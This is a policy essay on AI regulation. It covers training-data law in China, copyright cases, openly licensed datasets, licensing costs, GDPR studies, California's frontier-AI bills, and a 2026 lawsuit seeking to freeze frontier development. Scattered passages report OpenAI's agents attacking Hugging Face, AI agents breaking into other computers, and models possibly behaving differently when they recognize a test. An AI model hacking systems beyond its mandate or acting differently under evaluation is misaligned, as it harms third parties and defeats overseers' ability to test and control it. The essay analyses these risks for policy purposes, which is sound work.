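China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of public generative AI services to use training data from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property. Providers need consent or another legal basis to train on personal information. Regulators can ask where the training data came from and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

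The rules are looser than they sound. They apply only to models offered to the Chinese public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that officials had revised the draft substantially to tolerate immature services and encourage innovation. The intellectual property clause forbids infringement without saying whether unlicensed training infringes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) described this vagueness as probably deliberate.

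But Chinese developers have duties that American ones don't. They must keep their models from producing content that could undermine the socialist system, and services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment.

### Ultraman and Medusa in court

Two of the first Chinese rulings on generative AI and copyright concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated images of Ultraman for users, according to Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case*. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court did not rule on training because another company had supplied the image generator, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* takes the small award as a sign that AI's strategic importance was central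 to the decision.

The second case came closer to the question of training. Users of a platform in Hangzhou had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing image model a new character or style. The platform's operator said it only provided neutral tools. The courts held the operator liable for not doing enough to prevent infringement, and it lost its appeal in December 2024. The copyright holder was awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) of the 300,000 it had asked for.

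In *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the international law firm CMS reports that the Hangzhou judges favored a lenient standard for training models and a stricter one for their output. CMS calls the ruling the first Chinese judgment that training is fair use. That seems too strong, because the case was about the operator's responsibility for its users, and the operator lost.

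A Shanghai court was less lenient, holding in November 2025 that a man named Li had infringed copyright by copying a cartoon character called Medusa to train a LoRA for commercial purposes, according to the summary of *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that he lost his appeal in May 2026, while the platform he had used was cleared of liability.

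### China's highest court leaves the question open

On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes. The guidance has no rule on whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian, a senior judge, said opinions had differed too much for the court to set one, Meng (2026) reported for *Beijing Youth Daily*.

The financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that the two sides argued much as they do in the United States, although opponents of unlicensed training also said that the fair use provisions in Chinese copyright law do not allow it. The court did help copyright owners with evidence. If an owner shows that a model produced something very similar to their work, a developer that denies infringement has to show where its training data came from.

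The guidance is more definite about personal data. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Disputes Involving AI* (2026), developers may generally train on lawfully public information within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. They need consent if the use would significantly affect the person. Judges consider how sensitive the information is and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. This approach resembles the EU's legitimate-interest test and is stricter than most American state privacy laws, which generally don't cover public information. On paper, then, American developers have freer access to personal data than Chinese developers.

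Chinese law on AI training may not be enforced in practice. You Yunting (2026), a Chinese intellectual property lawyer, points out that developers still need separate consent for sensitive data such as faces and voices, which they can't realistically get from everyone. He expects their training data to remain a black box. Chinese authorities do punish some copying. China Daily's *Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison* reports the sentencing of people who used AI to alter an artist's illustrations and sold the results as jigsaw puzzles. But those defendants were users of AI tools, and neither the Ultraman cases nor the Medusa case concerned the training of a leading language model.

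OpenAI's claim is therefore fairly accurate about Chinese enforcement but inaccurate about Chinese law. The small Chinese awards are also a little misleading, because the Hangzhou court awarded about $4,200 over one character, more than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid. Anthropic's total was much larger because a single class action covered about 480,000 works.

### What holds Chinese developers back

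Even if Chinese developers can copy whatever they like, this matters to the race argument only if data limits them, and most of the evidence suggests that chips limit them more. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It expects Huawei's 2026 chips to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. Stopping the smuggling would probably do more to preserve the American lead than any change to copyright law.

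Chinese companies also have less money. Epoch estimates that the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude Chinese government spending.

China's clearest advantage is energy. TIME quotes an expert who calls energy the input on which the United States is least competitive, so if China gets more chips, it will have less trouble powering them than the United States would. The evidence on talent is mixed. The United States still has a larger share of top researchers than China, but far fewer are moving there than before.

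The best source for OpenAI's side is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*, which lists data, energy and talent among China's strengths. But it also argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input, which implies that extra data would do little for China while it is short of chips.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, according to TIME. Recent reports disagree about whether the gap is growing. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese laboratories catching up through efficiency. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

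Nobody has ruled out that free data is the reason China is only months behind with about a seventh of the computing power, which would support the race argument. But US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. If that is how China keeps up, a copyright exemption might not widen the American lead much, because Chinese developers would be able to learn from the improved American models.

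### "Impossible" without copyrighted works

OpenAI made the best-known version of the necessity argument in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a House of Lords committee, which published it in January 2024. The company wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials." It said that using only public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

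Taken literally, the first statement is almost certainly true, but it doesn't support an exemption. Copyright applies automatically to nearly everything people write, including blog posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles. A developer who trained only on Wikipedia would therefore be using copyrighted material, even though Wikipedia's contributors let anyone reuse their articles under an open license.

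To justify an exemption, OpenAI would have to show that developers need works whose owners have not given permission, and that they can't buy that permission. The alternative OpenAI considered left out modern text that is openly licensed or that developers pay to use. Yet in the same answer, OpenAI said that it licensed some of its training data and had made a deal with the Associated Press.

### The Common Pile

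Researchers have since tested how far a developer can get with open text alone. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, did this in several steps:

1. They collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or had an open license. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, court opinions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out works whose licenses forbid commercial use, and text written by other AI models.
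2. They removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and personal details such as email addresses.
3. They trained small models on individual sources to find out which were most useful, and gave those more weight.
4. They trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One processed 1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the other processed 2 trillion.
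5. They compared the Comma models with models of about the same size whose developers had used a similar amount of mostly unlicensed text.

The first Comma model beat its rivals on more than half of the tests and did especially well on academic knowledge and programming. It was worse at everyday common sense, possibly because the collection contained few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second Comma model was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size.

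Comma's results disprove the claim that nobody can train a useful language model on open text. But the rival models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues included it only for reference, because its developer had used so much more training text.

Openly licensed text is also scarce. The researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and a model learns less from each repetition. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, contains 154 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used to train Qwen3.

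Comma is far from the frontier. Training takes about six computing operations per parameter per token, so the second Comma model needed roughly 8 × 10^22 operations. Illinois's SB 3444 would have set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, more than a thousand times as many.

### Newer open collections

Later experiments have improved on the Common Pile without settling the question. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds synthetic text, written by AI models, to make up for the shortage of openly licensed conversations and worked reasoning, and concludes that capable models don't require indiscriminate scraping. However, not all of its sources are expressly licensed. Even a model with a permissive license may have been trained on unlicensed books, in which case its synthetic text still depends on that earlier copying. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text from the Common Pile for this reason.

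*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared several datasets by training models on each in the same way. Comma's data did worse than every carefully filtered dataset of ordinary web text, at every size tested. MixtureVitae came close to FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web dataset, but mainly because of two tests that reward practice with instructions and questions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. The researchers concluded that a dataset's license status does not predict performance by itself, since filtering and the mix of sources also matter.

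Obeying the rule can have very little effect on a model's accuracy at a narrow task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes an existing model adapted to judge the evidence in articles. Using only permissively licensed articles reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. That figure may overstate the effect of the licenses, because the restricted version was trained on only about half as many articles.

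The models in these experiments are all far smaller than a frontier model, so the experiments can't show whether open text would be enough to train one. OpenAI's claim is plausible for developers that don't pay for any training text, but developers can also pay for text they can't get for free.

### How large is the licensing market?

A market for training data exists. Reddit told investors in 2024 that its data licenses were worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reported in August that Apple planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on news content and would pay publishers when its assistant Siri used their articles. At least part of that money would pay for the use of articles in Siri's answers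 rather than for training.

On these figures, the known deals are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Paying for everything developers use would cost much more. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions. The deals show that developers can license a lot of valuable text from large owners, but not that they could license everything they now copy.

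### Could a leading developer afford the bill?

Anthropic is a useful example because its copyright bill is public. When it agreed to pay $1.5 billion in September 2025, its revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the settlement was about 30% of a year's revenue. By April 2026 it said its revenue was above $30 billion a year, and the same settlement would have been about 5% of that. It had also committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, one of its suppliers.

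A license might cost more or less than the settlement. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year license, which the author and publisher would split. The table applies that price to larger collections, assuming 100,000 tokens per book.

| What the developer pays for | Total | Cost per year | Share of $30 billion in revenue |
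|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | One-time payment | 5% |
| Licenses for 480,000 books | $2.4 billion | $800 million | 3% |
| Licenses for 7 million books | $35 billion | $11.7 billion | 39% |
| Licenses for 36 trillion tokens | $1.8 trillion | $600 billion | 2,000% |

Anthropic could afford the first two bills. The third would be very hard to afford, especially since computing takes much of the company's revenue. The last is absurd, but it rests on the unrealistic assumption that every web page would cost as much as a published book. If the company spent $3 billion a year, a tenth of its revenue, it could pay about $25 for each book's worth of text.

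At that price, finding a blogger and agreeing on terms would often cost more than the license. This is a good argument for a collective scheme like the one India has proposed.

### Small companies and open projects

By contrast, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to pay 80 times its revenue to license the same 480,000 books, because a flat price per book is the same for buyers of every size. Large developers could therefore tolerate a strict copyright rule that kept new competitors out. Royalties based on revenue would avoid this problem, and payment by usage, as in Apple's plan, might too.

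Another problem for open projects is that many of them publish their training data so that other researchers can check and reuse it, and paid licenses usually forbid publishing the data. An exception for training might not help, because it may let a laboratory copy a novel without letting it publish the copy. Openly licensed text is therefore valuable to these projects even if it produces a somewhat weaker model. A narrow exception for noncommercial research, like Britain's, also suits them better than a general exemption would.

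### What happened after relief was refused

Large developers have generally done well after losing these disputes. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the week of its settlement, and a year later it was ahead of its competitors. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, a year in which American companies attracted 23 times as much private AI investment as Chinese ones. Meta resumed its training plans in Europe after pausing them for nearly a year.

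Users sometimes had to wait for AI products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most other countries, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. Europeans got Meta's AI assistant in March 2025, well over a year after Americans did. The worst outcome was for ROSS, a small company that closed in 2021, years before any court ruled on its fair use defense, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

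These before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence that refusing relief does no harm. AI investment was rising almost everywhere, so Anthropic might have raised more without the lawsuit. Investors may also have welcomed the settlement because it removed a much larger risk. Anthropic had won on training itself, so it had not lost everything it asked for. People also tend to remember the companies that survived, while start-ups that were never founded because their founders feared a lawsuit are hard to count.

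Evidence on the other side needs the same caution. Meta blamed regulators for its European delay, but companies also delay products to translate them or finish testing. Anthropic proposed a large investment in Australia even after the country ruled out a copyright exception, but it linked the money to certainty about copyright, so either side could cite the proposal as a success.

### How data protection law affected innovation

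Economists have better methods for studying the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. A common one is to compare the change in Europe with the change in a similar place over the same period. For example, if investment rose by 10% in Europe and 30% in the United States, they would estimate that the GDPR reduced investment growth by 20 percentage points. This estimate is right only if investment would have grown at the same rate in both places without the GDPR.

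Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, with records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and doing 15% less processing. The researchers estimated that this was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data, which appears to be the source of the figure that Mario Draghi cited. The study is strong evidence that the law had a real cost. But storing less personal data was one of the law's purposes, so part of the reduction is a success. The study also didn't measure what people gained in privacy.

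In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals and found that investment in European technology companies fell relative to the United States, particularly for young companies. Some investors may have moved their money from Europe to America, and the comparison would count that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

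*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. However, the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers any app that serves Europeans. Some of the apps that left may also have abused people's data.

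All three studies cover a period before ChatGPT and mostly concern companies that handle data about their own customers. They give Europe good reason to make compliance cheaper, especially for small companies, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer needs an exemption to train on strangers' posts.

The closest evidence on AI comes from Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks. The study measured the effect of suddenly losing a chatbot, not the effect of making its developer follow privacy law from the start.

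## Can AI be exceptional enough for safety rules but not for exemptions?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei asked for both stricter and looser rules: he proposed that the US government be able to block unsafe frontier models, and that drug regulators prepare to move faster on medicines that AI helps to discover. Both proposals start from the belief that AI is unlike earlier technologies, but that belief could support special duties, special privileges, both or neither.

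Amodei's request about drugs is a fairly good example of how to ask for relief. A medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulatory review, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates for review. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions in place of particular tests, such as toxicology studies in several animal species, so that they can drop those tests once the predictions are reliable. He also says regulators should avoid "excessive skepticism" about AI-driven advances. This argument is weaker, because how skeptical they should be depends on how the drugs perform in trials, not on who or what designed them.

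### Naming the feature and the rule

Anyone who argues that the law should change because AI is exceptional has to name a feature of AI and a rule, and explain why the feature stops the rule from achieving its purpose.

| Feature of AI, if real | Rule it affects | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| One accident could do more damage than the developer can pay for | Tort law, which mostly acts after an injury | Compulsory precautions before release |
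| Training copies books without showing them to readers | Copyright's limits on copying | Fair use for some training |
| A company that slows down alone loses to its rivals | Antitrust limits on agreements between competitors | A public rule that binds all of them |
| AI may bring large economic benefits | None in particular | Public funding, perhaps |

A person can therefore believe that AI is too dangerous to leave to tort law and still expect developers to pay novelists, since paying them does not increase the risk that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus. A copyright scholar might also consistently think that training is fair use and that AI needs no safety law of its own.

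Arguments about AI are inconsistent when they use the same feature in opposite ways. For example, a developer contradicts itself if it says it should not be liable because nobody could have predicted what its model did, but tells legislators that it understands its models well enough to need no safety rules.

A statute can cover models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power without settling what intelligence is. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore go too far when they argue that policy aimed at "AI" will necessarily fail because the word doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies.

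### Four positions

The Cato Institute largely wants ordinary law to apply to AI, with no special duties. It argues that general laws target harms instead of technologies, so they adapt when technology changes and don't favor particular products. For example, when lawyers filed briefs citing cases a chatbot had invented, judges punished them under existing professional rules. In 2024 the body that oversees American stockbrokers reminded its members that its existing rules covered their use of AI, and added no new ones.

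Cato is less neutral than it may seem, because it also supports regulatory sandboxes, which it describes as a possible step toward "more significant deregulation". Legislators should repeal an obsolete rule for everyone, but a company's use of AI is a poor reason to waive a rule that still protects people. The better part of Cato's case is that a short trial can help officials find out whether a rule is obsolete or still protects people.

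Others want ordinary law plus special duties. Anthropic took this position on liability in Illinois, where it opposed SB 3444, the safe harbor OpenAI preferred, and supported the audit law that passed instead. Restaurants are already subject to both kinds of law. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill, and a customer who gets food poisoning anyway can still sue to recover the hospital bill, which the inspection system doesn't cover.

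The House Republicans behind the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws wanted exemptions without new duties. Their supporters can borrow an argument from Amodei, who says that legislators in 2023 and 2024 risked writing rules that missed the most important dangers. Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy had this problem. Amodei writes that requirements of little value can take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. This is a reason to be slow in writing rules about future models, but it doesn't explain why a state should stop enforcing a law about hiring software that employers already use.

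Finally, some legislators and companies want to trade exemptions for duties, as in SB 3444 and the federal bills that would replace state laws with national ones. Combining the two can win votes that neither would get alone, and developers may accept heavier duties if they have to follow only one set. The fairness of the trade depends on whether the new duty serves the same purpose as the old rule. The nuclear industry's insurance fund compensates victims, as a lawsuit would, but publishing a safety protocol does not.

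### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganize around those products, which takes decades. Safety rules in those industries slow adoption further. They conclude that society has time to notice problems and respond.

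"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build powerful models. Email providers, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. The paper argues that restricting models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies making no mistakes. It does support ways of gathering evidence, such as incident reports.

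This argument works against exemptions as well as special restrictions. If AI will spread over decades like electricity, no emergency requires a government to suspend copyright or preempt state law this year.

People who think catastrophic risk is distinctive can accept much of this about hospitals and banks. They worry about harms that don't depend on slow adoption. Hugging Face, for example, did not have to buy or install anything for OpenAI's agents to attack it. Developers can also copy a dangerous model thousands of times in a day, which nobody can do with a power station.

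Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents used hacking, an old problem with known defenses, and that the attack is a reason to improve those defenses. That is a good answer for attacks of this size, but a weaker one for an engineered virus, which a security update can't stop. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely the worst cases are. They could still agree on a rule that requires developers to test for them, because the tests would also help settle the disagreement.

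### SB 1047 and SB 53

California had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

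Some opponents said the law should punish people who misuse AI, as it already does, rather than regulate the technology. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, argued that those who abuse a model should be responsible, not its developer. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a bomb, and said legislators should regulate the bomb.

Existing criminal law works well when a man asks a chatbot to help him write threatening letters. But a law against mass murder does little good once the murders have happened, and it doesn't apply to an AI agent that acts on its own. A company that claims existing law is enough should also accept negligence suits under that law, including suits over misuse it could have foreseen. Y Combinator's version of the claim would protect companies more than existing law does, since existing law sometimes holds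 a careless company responsible for another person's crime.

OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds, saying that Congress should handle frontier safety and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic at first asked for major changes that would drop most enforcement before harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible if their careless precautions led to a catastrophe. After Wiener made some of these changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, even when companies used them for harmless things, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

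A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted certain federal or European commitments. Some technology trade groups opposed the bill and preferred a national standard.

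Amodei says Anthropic favored transparency in this period because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and because the reports would help legislators write better rules later. That would explain why the company was lukewarm about SB 1047 and keen on SB 53, but SB 53 was also the cheaper law for Anthropic.

### Rules like those for aircraft

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at finding security flaws. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it:

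- Outside evaluators would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks, but only for those four reasons and with protections against political favoritism.
- Developers would have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

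The evaluators could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear material, but he does not propose them yet.

Aviation is a precedent for combining special duties with ordinary law. An aircraft maker needs government approval and can still be sued if a badly designed plane crashes. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2016 that federal approval of a design does not generally block such suits. Congress did exempt makers of small planes from most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old, but only in 1994, decades after the safety rules.

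The comparison is weaker on testing. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks. Evaluators have no comparable measure of whether a model will escape human control, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. So a regulator could approve a dangerous model with more confidence than the evidence supports. Amodei's proposal also focuses on release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack.

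Aviation also shows the risk of letting a company's employees review the safety of its own product. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI evaluators would face similar pressure if developers could choose and pay them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, says the real strategy of Anthropic's Dario Amodei is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. He says Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks predicted a new agency would create long queues for models and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

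Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the charge in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests, that a start-up with ten employees could not cope with complex compliance rules, and that restricting open models, which anyone can download, would push customers toward companies like Anthropic.

Amodei replied in August that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Those rules would not apply to a ten-person start-up, which can't afford to train a frontier model. A few million dollars for testing would not be much of a barrier for a company that spends $100 million on training. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow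 food safety and labor rules.

The criticism about open models is harder to answer. Amodei's threshold is based on computing power, so on paper it applies equally to open and closed models. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers after a failed test, and it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore probably demand more before an open model is released. The regulator would have a sound safety reason, but the stricter demands would still help Anthropic commercially. A threshold fixed in computing operations would also cover smaller companies as chips get cheaper, unless somebody kept raising it.

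Amodei's motives can't settle whether a rule is good. Car makers might welcome a crash test that their rivals find expensive, and the test could still save lives. Regulatory capture is easier to detect in a rule's details, such as who writes the tests, whether small companies get help paying for them, and whether a rejected developer can appeal. Requests for exemptions should face the same suspicion, because immunity from lawsuits or a favorable copyright ruling is also worth a great deal to the companies that ask for it.

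Sacks also treats AI as exceptional. He says it is "too powerful to centralize", but he uses that claim to argue for fewer rules.

### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union imposed special duties on AI in its AI Act of 2024 and then postponed many of them. Under the original timetable, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education would have applied from August 2, 2026. Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, would have followed a year later.

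The European Commission proposed the delay in its Digital Omnibus on grounds of competitiveness, but also because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and some countries had not appointed regulators. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case the standards were never finished. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the two deadlines to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

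The missing standards were a good reason for a delay, because a company that must prove its hiring software is accurate enough needs to know how regulators will measure accuracy. Competitiveness is a much weaker reason, because European companies will still have American and Chinese rivals in December 2027, and anyone who wants a second delay can use the same argument.

The postponement is a temporary exemption. For 16 months, the people affected, including job applicants rejected by an automated system, will lack the Act's new protections, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. The delay did not affect the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025, and those developers already had a code of practice to follow. Europe therefore delayed its rules on more familiar harms while keeping those for models that might cause a catastrophe.

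### No exemption from the laws on the books

Existing law can also restrain AI companies. In April 2023 four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems. Announcing the statement, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there is no AI exemption, a line Cato attributes to Rohit Chopra.

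That December, the FTC used one such power, its general authority over unfair business practices, against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition software that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and it agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order against further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

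Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
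- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

### The executives' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon".

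Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than others. Musk made his remark in 2014, and Sam Altman joked about the end of the world in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Neither was describing a product sold today. Luccioni and LaCroix would also warn against taking such statements at face value, since they think executives' alarm serves as marketing by implying that the technology is immensely powerful.

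A company has less reason to exaggerate danger when it addresses its shareholders. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning makes it harder for the company to argue in court that a catastrophe is too fanciful to consider. It doesn't prove that developing AI is unlawful, because companies must disclose serious risks to investors whether or not they are doing anything wrong.

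The plaintiffs say that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products as inevitable. They are asking, in effect, for AI companies to be treated like companies in other industries. But courts don't usually shut down other dangerous industries. Car makers know that their products will be involved in thousands of deaths every year, and judges hold them responsible for particular defects instead of banning cars.

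### Can the lawsuit succeed?

The plaintiffs have a good chance of showing that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A unanimous state supreme court held that such spending can be enough in a case where a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy (Evans, 2023, *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*). The spending has to serve a genuine mission that the group already had, and preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

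The claim about hacking is the strongest of the five, because statutes already forbid breaking into other people's computers. But those statutes generally require a person to act knowingly, and the companies will say they never told their agents to attack anyone. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so for that claim the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that the practice is "unfair" or a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of property.

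A judge may also decline to decide the case. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent*, a California appeals court explained that courts can stay out of unfair competition cases that require them to settle complex economic policy, which is better left to legislators or agencies. They can also refuse to issue an order that would be too burdensome to supervise. Whether five of the world's largest AI developers should stop work is a highly complex question of economic policy. To enforce a freeze, a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and monitor training in data centers across the country.

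The plaintiffs can cite an appeal over how temperature affects the price of motor fuel. According to a summary on InforMEA, an environmental law database, the court allowed judges to decline a case only if some other mechanism could resolve the complaint, and an agency's power to act in the future was not enough. California has SB 53, but that law mostly requires disclosure, and nobody can use it to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The companies will answer that legislators considered frontier AI and chose disclosure.

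Courts have little precedent for lawsuits that seek to prevent the end of the world. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a European particle accelerator, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls this the most extreme application ever made for a preliminary injunction. The men lost, but no court decided whether the collider was safe.

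The AI plaintiffs have better evidence than the collider plaintiffs had. The physicists denied that their collider was dangerous, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how their reasons changed. In 1999 they assured the public that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but the later debate was partly about whether such a black hole would evaporate. AI executives, by contrast, say that their technology might cause a disaster, and their companies' AI agents have already attacked real targets.

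Even so, a complete freeze is very unlikely. Lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September, before the groups filed, were already doubtful about suits of this kind. Judges normally fit an order to the violation, so if these plaintiffs proved unlawful hacking, the natural remedy would be to make the companies contain and monitor their agents better. Even without an order, the groups might benefit, because they can demand internal documents about safety if the case survives the first motions to dismiss.

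Four of the five companies are also defendants in *Buist*, the antitrust suit that accuses them of agreeing to slow AI down, while a suit in another court accuses them of failing to stop it. An order from the San Francisco judge would solve part of that problem, because obeying a court order is not conspiring with rivals.

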